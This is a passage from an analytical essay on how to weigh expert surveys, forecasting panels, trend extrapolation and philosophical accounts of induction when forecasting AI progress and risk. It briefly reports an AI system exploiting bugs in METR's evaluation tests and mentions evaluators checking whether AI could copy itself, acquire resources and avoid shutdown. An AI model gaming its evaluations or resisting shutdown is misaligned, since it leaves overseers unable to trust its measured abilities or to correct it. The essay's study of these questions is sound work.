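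The last of these is the most persuasive, and makes it very unlikely that a minority of worried activists produced the result. It is weaker evidence about researchers who ignore all such surveys, because even the least interested respondents were willing to spend a quarter of an hour on this one. The project found that women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, but they expected advanced AI sooner and thought it more dangerous, so their lower response rate reduced the risk figure.

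A survey of AI researchers leaves out many skeptics before anyone is invited, because people who think AI will never amount to much rarely make a career of it. It may also miss people at the other extreme. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses. Those staff might have given earlier dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. Those heads have seen unreleased systems, but they also have an incentive to impress investors.

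The definition of an expert can also bias the result. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, defined them as people with knowledge or experience of identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI. That definition makes sense for a study that ranks such harms, but people who consider the harms exaggerated are unlikely to work on them. Agreement within this group that a harm is serious is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among AI researchers in general.

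AI researchers in general have a different weakness. Many of them have never studied the risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as money and computing power. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. They may be unconcerned because they haven't come across the arguments, or they may not have read them because they never thought the danger was real.

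### What a median leaves out

In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The median respondent prefers the current pace, which was the least popular of the three answers. A minister who heard only the median might think that researchers were content with the current pace.

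Answers about extreme risk also vary widely. Respondents estimated the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2024 the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, but the mean was 18%, because 26% of respondents answered at least 25%.

It is also unclear which outcome the number refers to. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about the 2023 survey that announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But respondents could also count outcomes in which people survive without any power over their future. AI Impacts concedes that it can't tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Researchers who put the risk at 10% may also worry more about something else. When another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns,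 only 3% named existential risk as their primary one.

An average date can mislead in a similar way. Suppose half the field is sure that high-level machine intelligence will arrive in the 2030s, and the other half is sure it will arrive in the 2080s. The average probability would reach 50% at the end of the 2030s and stay there until the 2080s, so the reported date would be about 2040. If one person switched from the earlier date to the later one, the reported date could move to the 2080s. Real answers are less neatly split, but AI Impacts reported that individuals disagreed a lot in 2023 on both timing questions.

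We can separate disagreement between experts from the doubt that each expert has about her own forecast. If we pool all the experts' probability distributions for a date, the variance of the pool is

$$\text{average variance of each expert's own distribution}+\text{variance of the experts' mean dates}$$

Murphy and colleagues found that each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each accounted for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. For example, if each expert's forecast has a standard deviation of 14 years, and the experts' mean dates also have a standard deviation of 14 years, the pooled forecast has a standard deviation of about 20 years. Even if the experts talked until they all gave the same mean date, the pooled forecast would still have a standard deviation of 14 years.

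### A forecast about a future consensus

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe, and every month it surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

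The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which is only indirectly a question about whether one will exist. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The institute then asked when this agreement would happen, if it happens at all. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

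The claim that experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050 omits the condition attached to that estimate. A forecaster who gave the median expert's answers to both questions would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 50% = 40%. Her estimate would reach 50% only when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, around 2057 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

A forecast of what a panel will say is easy to misread. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid. It first reported the answers as if they were probabilities. But a panelist who is sure that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid, so she would answer 20% for rapid progress while thinking it had almost no chance. The institute revised its report after readers pointed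 this out, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this mistake because its answer is the probability of a majority.

Dates for AGI also can't be compared across surveys without comparing how each survey defines AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, in which 22% said AGI already exists. The poll's definition required only a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. These researchers might well agree with the institute's panel that no system yet meets its much stricter definition.

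Another of the panel's forecasts is closer to the month-long project. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI system will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people eight hours. The median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. If a system's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon, such a system would have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, about two doublings short of a working month. Both medians therefore imply that a month-long horizon by the end of 2028 is less likely than not.

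The panel's shorter forecast gives a reason to doubt this. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public all expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be between 3 and 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecasts of three very different groups were therefore close together but probably all too low.

### Four months of argument

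If experts disagree because they have not heard each other's reasons, discussion should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave participants plenty of time for discussion. According to the institute's summary, written with Hadshar, 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts, went through four stages over four months. The institute rewarded them for persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts.

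At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Few people had changed their minds much.

Lehrer and Wagner would say that each side had shown very little respect for the other's judgment. If a superforecaster at 0.38% had given the AI experts' view a weight of only 10%, she would have moved to

$$0.9\times 0.38\%+0.1\times 3\%\approx 0.64\%$$

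in a single round. Each side could defend its refusal to move. The superforecasters could say that people who study AI risk for a living are bound to take it seriously, and the experts could say that skill at forecasting elections is no guide to a technology that has never existed. Their records do not settle the matter, since the two groups were about equally accurate on the tournament's short-term questions overall.

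In 2024 the institute published a smaller study designed to find the source of the disagreement. It brought together 22 people, half of them sceptical about the danger from AI and half concerned. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

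Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would discover that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point. So even people trying hard to find a decisive test did not expect the next few years to bring them much closer.

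They agreed much more about the distant future. The institute asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the dispute may therefore be about how soon AI could do such damage and how bad it would be, rather than whether powerful AI is dangerous at all. Because the institute picked these people for their disagreement, the study doesn't measure how common each view is.

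### Many answers, little separate evidence

Researchers' expectations used to be stable. The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in a 2019 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey. Zhang and colleagues report the 2019 survey, of 296 researchers, in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions that they had changed the definition. Someone who looked at all three surveys in 2022 might have concluded that the field had a settled view.

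OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and by October 2023 the forecast date was 12 years earlier than before. This large change shows how much researchers' forecasts depended on the same public evidence. The earlier surveys agreed because researchers were making the same assumptions about how fast AI would improve, and their agreement did not make those assumptions more reliable.

A large sample does not correct errors that experts share. When 51% of 1,489 respondents give a risk of at least 10%, the margin of error from sampling is about 2.5 percentage points. With ten times as many respondents, it would be less than one point. If those who answered are typical, this margin measures how precisely the survey estimates what researchers like them believe, not how far those beliefs are from the truth.

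Miller's conditions for a trustworthy consensus include diversity among both the people and the evidence. AI researchers meet the first condition fairly well. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed respondents in industry and in universities, including people who had studied in the United States, Europe and Asia. Each group's median estimate of extreme risk was at least 5%, so no single employer or country explains the result.

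AI experts have less independent evidence than volcanologists do. A volcanologist who measures gas and one who measures the swelling of the ground can each discover that the other is wrong, whereas AI researchers mostly watch the same products and benchmarks. Even forecasts that extrapolate different measurements, such as computing power and METR's time horizons, aren't fully independent, because growth in computing power helps to lengthen the time horizons. The surveys also mostly record what people expect without their reasons, so an outsider can't count the separate lines of reasoning behind a median. The institute's panel is more informative because its members explained their forecasts, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of those explanations.

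### When experts have to agree on a text

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is the work of more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on it. The experts had to settle on wording that people with very different views could accept, whereas survey respondents don't have to agree with one another.

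They wrote that between now and 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for example because AI systems speed up AI research. They did not assign probabilities to these outcomes.

Negotiation tends to produce such wide ranges because the easiest way to settle a dispute about two outcomes is to include both. It also hides how many authors lean each way, which a survey would show. People can accept the word "plausibly" while meaning different things by it, as the delegates in Cairo did with "reproductive rights".

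Still, the range is useful to a minister who has heard a confident forecast. If an adviser tells him that AI is certain to stall before 2030, or certain to take off, he knows that a large and varied group of specialists would not rule out the opposite. He can reasonably ask the adviser what she knows that they don't. But if one adviser gives the month-long project an 80% chance by the end of 2028 and another gives it 5%, the report doesn't help him choose between them, because both numbers are compatible with its range.

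## What to do when the standards disagree

The three standards give dates for AI that are years or decades apart. By 2026, the AI Futures Project's model had led one of its forecasters to expect an automated coder by mid-2028, METR's extrapolated trend put month-long test tasks between early 2027 and early 2028, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave 2050 for AGI.

The three dates conflict less than they seem to, because they are for different milestones. A system might write all of a company's software and still be unable to do a lawyer's job. But forecasts of the same milestone also disagree. METR's trend reaches a month-long horizon well before the end of 2028, while the panel's forecasts imply a less than 50% chance of this. A minister who wants a single probability needs to know which to rely on.

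None of the three standards can support a forecast alone, so we can't rank them once and for all, for example by always preferring data to opinion.

### Why each standard needs the others

A model needs data for its inputs, as Cotra's mistaken figure for the growth of algorithms showed.

Expert agreement justifies a forecast only if there is evidence that the experts who agree are reliable. Levy accepts that when an expert's peers agree with her, we have some evidence that she hasn't made a mistake. But he points out that it is hard to judge why they agree. An outsider can easily look up how often other scientists cite a dissenter. If they rarely do, her evidence may be weak, or they may be shutting her out because she disagrees with them.

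Even a record of successful forecasts supports the next one only if the future resembles the past, and the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1739 that we can't justify this assumption. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs the argument with Hume's example of bread. Bread has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us too. Pure reasoning can't establish that it will, because reasoning can only rule out contradictions, and a poisonous loaf wouldn't be a contradiction. Experience can't establish it either, because every argument from past experience to the future assumes that the future will resemble the past.

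It is circular to defend predicting from the past by saying that it has always worked, because the argument relies on the method it defends. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, repeats the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of someone who always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far. This person's method has always failed, so by that method he should expect it to succeed next time. His argument is absurd, but it also relies on the method it defends.

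The philosopher P. F. Strawson thought it was confused to ask for a justification of induction. In his view, being reasonable just means matching one's confidence to the evidence, so asking whether induction is reasonable is like asking whether the law of the land is legal. But he conceded that whether induction will keep working is a separate, factual question, and a forecaster has to answer that question.

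Hume did not want people to stop predicting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* notes that he even gave rules for telling good causal inferences from bad ones. Nobody seriously worries that the next loaf of bread won't nourish them, but it is reasonable to worry that time horizons will stop doubling, because growth can end when money or chips run out. More data on past doublings can't remove that worry, so a forecaster also needs a model of what has driven the growth and how long it can last.

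### Reichenbach's defence of induction

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, accepted Hume's argument and looked for a weaker kind of justification for induction. He compared induction to an operation on a very sick patient. The doctor doesn't know whether the operation will save him, but she knows that if anything can, the operation can.

Reichenbach's rule is to expect an event to keep happening about as often as it has so far. If it has happened m times in n cases, the forecast frequency is m/n. If this frequency approaches a limit as cases accumulate, then by definition the forecasts will eventually come within any chosen margin of error of that limit and stay there. If there is no limit, no method could have found one, so someone who follows the rule has lost nothing by trying.

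This argument doesn't help much with a small number of cases. A rival rule could add 5/n to the observed frequency, where n is the number of cases. If an event has happened in 3 of 10 cases, Reichenbach's rule gives 30% and the rival gives 80%. After 300 events in 1,000 cases, they give 30% and 30.5%. Both approach the same limit, so the argument supports both equally, but a forecaster with ten cases has to choose between them. Reichenbach preferred his own rule partly because it is simpler to use, which doesn't make it more accurate.

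Feldbacher-Escamilla (2019), in *Epistemic Engineering*, adds that the argument covers too little, because people can predict some series that have no limit. Suppose one sunny day is followed by two rainy ones, then four sunny, then eight rainy, and so on. The share of sunny days never settles, but anyone who notices the pattern can predict every day's weather.

Reichenbach also assumed that a forecaster loses nothing by trying. He compared the forecaster to a man fishing in an unexplored part of the sea, who should cast his net because he will certainly catch nothing otherwise. The philosopher Marc Lange objects that this is good advice only if casting the net has no drawbacks. A wrong forecast can do serious harm, so it may sometimes be better not to make one.

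The most serious objection is that another method might be better. A clairvoyant who sees the future directly is logically possible. Reichenbach replied that we could recognise her by her track record, but he didn't develop the idea. Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, treats this idea as one of two ways to rescue Reichenbach's account. Schurz has worked it out in detail.

### Schurz's development: induction about methods

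Schurz applies induction to methods of prediction instead of events, and calls this meta-induction. A meta-inductivist needs only the methods' forecasts and records, not an understanding of how they work. She could compare a model, a trend, an expert panel and even a clairvoyant, and combine their forecasts according to how well each has done so far.

Suppose she has m methods and n scored forecasts from each. Let L_i be the total loss of method i, for example the sum of its squared errors. She gives each method a weight proportional to

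$$e^{-\eta L_i},\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln m}{n+1}}$$

For example, after 50 forecasts a trend might have an average squared error of 0.16, a panel 0.20 and a model 0.25. Their weights would be 63%, 27% and 10%. If those averages stayed the same through 500 forecasts, the trend's weight would rise to 93%, because a record that long is much less likely to reflect luck.

Schurz then uses a theorem from machine learning. If each loss lies between 0 and 1, and losses are of a suitable kind such as squared errors, the blend's average loss can exceed that of the best method by at most

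$$1.77\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}$$

This holds for every sequence of events, even if someone deliberately chooses the outcomes to mislead her. She has to blend the methods gradually, because if she always copied the one with the best record, two methods could take turns being right, and she might switch to each one just as it began to fail.

So far the argument assumes nothing about the future and doesn't favour induction. If a clairvoyant had the best record, she would get most of the weight. Schurz then observes that methods that project past patterns have done better than guesswork and clairvoyance, so the meta-inductivist should keep relying on them. This isn't circular, because her reason for following good records is a theorem whose proof doesn't use the past success of induction.

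Schurz's answer to Hume is stronger than the circular one, because no similar theorem supports betting on the methods with the worst records. But the guarantee is only relative to the available methods, so if they are all bad, the blend may be bad too. The guarantee is also weak when records are short. With three methods and 100 scored forecasts, the blend's average loss could exceed the best method's by as much as 0.19. The difference in Brier score between a forecaster who always says 50% and one who correctly says 80% and 20% is only 0.09. Guaranteeing a gap smaller than that would take about 425 scored forecasts from each method. Blends usually do much better than this worst case, but nobody has hundreds of scored AI forecasts from a model, a trend and a panel on the same questions.

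The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg objects that Schurz's argument justifies relying on induction only now, and only for the next event. Schurz accepts that the justification depends on present evidence, as it does for any scientific theory. To cover more distant events, he extends the argument to cases where the order of the outcomes makes no difference to their probability. This condition is plausible for loaves of bread but much less so for AI progress, because developers change their methods and budgets every year.

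### When an equally good forecaster disagrees

Argument and consensus conflict most directly when someone has reasoned carefully and then learns that an equally capable person disagrees. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly.

Suppose two peers, Ruth and Walter, study the same measurements. Ruth gives the 2028 forecast a 20% chance and Walter gives it 80%. The measurements support 20%, so Walter has made a mistake, but neither knows this when they compare notes.

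The philosophers Adam Elga and David Christensen think that each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own, so both should move to 50%. They compare such cases to two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. If the friends have been right equally often in the past, neither can conclude from the disagreement alone that the other made the mistake. Anyone who reasoned that way could dismiss any number of critics. Christensen (2018) argues in *Epistemology of disagreement* that when other competent people disagree with us, we should often be much less confident than we would otherwise be.

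Thomas Kelly, another philosopher, objects that the measurements no longer make any difference. Ruth and Walter would have ended up at 50% whatever the measurements supported, and Walter's mistake would leave him in as good a position as Ruth. Kelly thinks that they should take account of both the disagreement and the original evidence. He offers no formula, but suppose we count the 20% that the measurements support as much as each person's opinion. The answer is then

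$$\frac{20\%+20\%+80\%}{3}=40\%$$

Kelly seems right that the measurements still count, but Walter can't easily follow his advice. Walter believes the measurements support 80%, so the same calculation takes him to 60%. Defenders of equal weight can also reply that moving to 50% is the right response to learning that one of two equally good judges has made a mistake, but doesn't excuse Walter's original mistake.

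Whether equal weight is correct depends partly on whether evidence that we are fallible should change our beliefs about anything else. *More hope for conciliationism* argues that if it should, something like equal weight probably follows, but leaves open whether it should. Since many capable philosophers reject equal weight, its defenders should, by their own rule, be less confident that it is true.

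A minister who hears Ruth and Walter disagree can't use Kelly's answer, even if it is correct, because he doesn't know which of them has read the measurements properly. Unless something distinguishes them, he has no reason to favour either, and 50% is a sensible place to start. Forecasters like Ruth and Walter can do better by looking for the step where their reasoning diverges, just as the two friends in the restaurant would take out a calculator.

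Many disputes about AI are not between peers. An employee of an AI company may have tested systems that an outside forecaster has never seen. She has a reason to move less than halfway toward his forecast, and he has a reason to move more than halfway toward hers if he can trust her to report honestly what she saw.

### Two models, each with its own data

Averaging forecasts hides the reasons they disagree, and those reasons may be more useful than the average. In *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), Mitroff and Turoff describe three systems of inquiry that use those reasons, which they name after Kant, Hegel and the American philosopher Edgar Singer.

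A Kantian system uses at least two models of a problem and collects data for each. Mitroff and Turoff argue that nobody can collect data without some theory about what to observe, so data collected under a single model often suit that model. METR, for example, measures how long tasks take people. This is the obvious thing to record if length is what makes tasks hard for AI, but it may miss other sources of difficulty.

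A Kantian analyst might therefore test the 2028 forecast with two models. In one, progress depends mainly on computation, so she collects figures on chips, spending and algorithms. In the other, it depends on how much judgement a project requires, so she collects employers' records of which projects AI systems finish without help. She also records each model's predictions for the next six months and later checks them. If both models, using different data, predict that AI systems will finish month-long projects by the end of 2028, the forecast has much better support than either model gives it alone. If they don't, she can look for the error in the assumptions and data that differ between them.

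Some early Delphi surveys worked in a similar way. The organisers of one, on the place of people with intellectual disabilities in society, wanted contributions from several professions because no single group understood the whole problem. They were not yet trying to reach a consensus.

Mitroff and Turoff recommend this approach for problems that are hard to define. It wastes time on simple ones, and a decision-maker who expects one best model may find several confusing.

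### One set of data, two opposed cases

A Hegelian system starts with two opposed views of a problem and applies both to the same data. Mitroff and Turoff's example comes from Richard Mason, a management researcher who studied a company where two groups of senior executives each had their own plan for its future. They had to choose quickly, and no technical study could show in time which plan was better.

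Mason interviewed both groups and listed their assumptions on a board, with each assumption opposite its rival. The executives had never seen them set out like this. He then went through the company's figures, such as its profits and return on investment, and showed that each was compatible with both plans. Once the executives saw that they had been arguing about their assumptions, and not about the figures as they had believed, they managed to agree on a new plan.

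The same exercise is possible for the 2028 forecast:

| Finding | Case for a month by the end of 2028 | Case for a later date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's doubling time is 89 days since 2024 but 196 days since 2019 | AI now helps with AI research, so growth will stay fast | Companies raised their spending quickly and can't do so for much longer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's tests | A system that can find hidden answers can also do difficult engineering | Nobody could leave such a system alone with a project for a month |
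| Systems manage much shorter tasks for employees than METR's trend implies | Employees are fast at their own work and give AI the hardest parts | Real projects require judgement that the tests leave out |

If the two sides look at both columns, they can see that much of their dispute is about something they could measure, namely whether AI is improving as fast at work that requires judgement as at work that a program can score. Someone who knew only one column might think that the findings settled the matter.

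The sides in Mason's method don't choose their own evidence, as they would in a trial, but a skilled advocate can still make a poor case look as good as a strong one. The method also doesn't produce a probability. Mason's executives felt they had examined their decision better than usual, but that doesn't show the new plan was better than the old ones.

### Is it the right question?

A Singerian system can include all the others, and its analysts also ask whether everyone has been working on the right question. They treat a model as an instruction to proceed as if something were true, and they can withdraw that instruction when it stops being useful. They study the people who chose the question, because their interests and training affect what they ask.

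A Singerian analyst would notice that the 2028 forecast is about software partly because programs can score software easily. She might ask why anyone chose a 50% success rate. A company that has to check every project may care more about how a system fails than about whether it succeeds half the time. She would also ask the minister what he wants to know. If he is worried about jobs, he may need a forecast of how much companies will pay for month-long projects, which could be very different from a forecast of when a system can first do them.

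*Philosophical Inquiry into Social Informatics* lists three ways to respond when a hypothesis conflicts with measurements: revise the hypothesis, for example by adding a variable; revise the methods of measurement; or tolerate the conflict until there is more evidence. All three are reasonable responses to the gap between METR's tests and the tasks that employees give AI. A forecaster could add a variable for how much judgement a task requires, time experienced employees instead of newcomers, or wait for another year of data.

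Singerian inquiry never ends, because there is always another variable to add or another person to consult. Mitroff and Turoff accept that it can be extremely expensive, but they argue that the inquirer can give a definite answer at any time, as long as she treats it as provisional.

### Cooke's method of weighting experts

Roger Cooke developed a more precise way to combine expert opinion with data. Each expert on one of his panels gives three values for each unknown quantity: one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. Some of the quantities are test questions whose answers the organisers know, or will soon learn, but the experts do not.

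If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will be below her low value, 45% between her low value and her median, 45% between her median and her high value, and 5% above that. Let p_i be these four expected shares and s_i the shares actually observed over N test questions. Cooke measures the mismatch by

$$2N\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

He then estimates the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. This probability is the expert's calibration score, so a score near 1 is excellent and one near 0 is very poor.

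An expert could achieve good calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores informativeness, which is higher when the expert concentrates her probabilities on fewer of the plausible values. He multiplies the two scores and gives each expert a weight proportional to the product. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen threshold get no weight.

Suppose three experts answer 20 test questions and then estimate the chance of a month-long horizon by the end of 2028. For each test question, they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, on average 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values will fall in those intervals.

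| Expert | True values in each interval | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight | 2028 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 44% | 30% |
| Omar | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 56% | 40% |
| Petra | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | almost 0 | 90% |

The panel's forecast is 36% with Cooke's weights, compared with 53% if the experts were weighted equally. Petra gets very little weight because half of the true values fell outside the ranges she thought would contain 90% of them. Omar gets more weight than Ines, although his calibration is worse, because his ranges were much more informative.

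### Does the weighting help?

Cooke's comparison of 49 panels favoured this kind of weighting. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen pointed out that Cooke had used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge the results, which can make the method look better than it is. When Clemen left out one question at a time and used the others to set the weights, he found no clear advantage over equal weighting. Cooke replied that this check is biased against his method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight just when the panel has to answer that question.

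In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke published a larger test with 33 newer panels. When they used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge the results, Cooke's weights beat equal weights on 32 of the 33 panels. They then set the weights with 80% of the questions and judged the results on the rest. Cooke's weights still did better on 26 panels, which would happen by luck about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good.

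However, this result depends on multiplying calibration by informativeness. On the questions Colson and Cooke held back, the weighted panels were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores were about three-quarters as high. Someone who mainly wants to avoid being surprised might reasonably prefer equal weights.

The calibration score also depends on how many questions the experts answer. Omar scored 0.62 on 20 questions. If he answered 100 questions and the same share of true values fell in each interval, he would score only 0.03, despite being no more overconfident. The longer test gives better evidence that he is overconfident, but it doesn't show that his forecasts are worth one-twentieth as much. The scores are therefore more useful for identifying badly overconfident experts than for dividing weight among good ones.

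### Test questions for AI forecasters

Cooke's weights are only as good as the test questions used to set them. A test on general topics would have given similar weights to the superforecasters and the experts in the 2022 tournament, although the experts did better on AI. A panel on AI progress therefore needs test questions about AI.

One good source of questions is results that someone has measured but not yet published. METR could ask how often a new system completes a set of private tasks. A company could ask how many of last month's AI-written code changes its engineers accepted without corrections. Experts can't look up the answers, and the organisers don't have to wait for them.

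The test should also include forecasts that organisers can score after six months, a year and two years, to show whether an expert's accuracy lasts. Forecasts written down several years ago are especially valuable, as long as organisers use all of them and not just the ones people remember.

The questions should cover different parts of the subject. Twenty questions about coding benchmarks might test little more than one would, so a few each on benchmarks, the price of computation, companies' spending, success on real projects and how many businesses use AI would be better. Some questions should cover areas where progress has disappointed people. Otherwise a forecaster who always expects rapid progress could get a high weight without being able to tell where progress will be fast or slow.

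## Should weakly justified AI forecasts guide policy?

Test questions can help a minister decide which forecasters of AI progress to trust, but nobody can devise a fair test for forecasts of human extinction. In the *Time* article *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) estimated about a 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI killing everyone. A minister who accepted that figure would find almost any restriction on AI worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ministers shouldn't base policy on this or any other estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

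### The case against extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor identify only three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic to accept her estimate. She can extend a pattern in past outcomes (induction), derive the estimate from a model (deduction), or offer her own judgement (subjective probability).

Forecasting by induction requires a reference class of similar past cases. A car insurer can use past drivers, and although its estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, they are accurate enough to set premiums. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested using extinct animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control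 of it. They admit that the difference between car insurance and AI extinction is one of degree. A Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, but forecasters could compare it with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties.

Forecasting by deduction requires a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any they have seen hit the Earth because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is a model like Cotra's, whose assumptions about the brain are much less well supported. Even a perfect model of when advanced AI will arrive would not show whether people could control it.

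The remaining possible justification is judgement. A forecaster who relies on it doesn't have to explain her number, but she still needs some basis for it. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons people gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of 100 or more, and found mostly speculation. One idea was that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. We can't use track records to decide whose speculation to trust, because they are weak evidence of skill at forecasting very rare events.

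The last premise is that a government, unlike someone who publishes odds for a horse race, owes people an explanation, because companies and citizens can't ignore a law. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A minister who restricts AI because of a forecast must therefore be able to give the public the reasons behind it, which he can't do if the forecaster has none.

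The conclusion depends on this last premise. If the numbers were merely unreliable, a minister might still use them because nothing better was available, just as people rely on unreliable predictions when they choose a career or a spouse.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that extinction estimates are probably too high. Some of their reasons are plausible, such as the claim that people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. Their argument about the logarithmic score is weaker. This score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. But as they concede in a note, her expected score is best if she reports the mean. If she thinks the right figure is equally likely to be one in a million or 10%, the mean is about 5%. That may be far too high, but she would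 also need it to calculate expected losses, so reporting it isn't a bias.

### How much applies to forecasts of capabilities?

The argument applies much less to forecasts of AI capabilities. Forecasters of time horizons have years of measurements and find out within months whether they were right about the next system. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. In a 2026 preface to the same essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good and that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI. They object to probabilities of extinction, which no one has obtained from a validated method.

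They also think that a forecast needs less justification when the policy is less drastic. A minister could reasonably use the 2028 forecast to decide how much to spend on retraining programmers. To ban systems that can do month-long projects, he would also need to show that such systems would cause harm, which is much harder to forecast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about 2026. They consider his predictions about the technology remarkably accurate but say that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he has conceded.

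A government can often tie a rule to measured AI capabilities instead of a forecast. Parliament could decide now that a company must admit outside auditors once one of its systems reaches a month-long horizon on specified tasks. If no system gets there by 2028, the rule will have placed very little burden on companies. Officials would still want a forecast to know whether they have one year or ten to train the auditors. They would also need a test that AI systems can't cheat on, which METR has found hard to build.

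### Can any uncertainty be a probability?

An employee of Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, defended probabilities for unique events. She pointed out that everyone makes claims about the future, and that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use the vague word "negligible". Numbers also let people follow how opinion changes. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while some newspapers were still publishing arguments that Russia would not invade.

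Forecasts of the invasion were useful even without an agreed reference class. But those forecasters could watch troops gather at the border and learned within weeks whether they were right, whereas nobody forecasting extinction has comparable signs to watch for.

Another of her examples supports her case, though perhaps not in the way she intended. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, this person would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand. These numbers are incoherent, because a 1% chance of an attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. If the person had only said they would be "much more worried", no one could have found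 the mistake.

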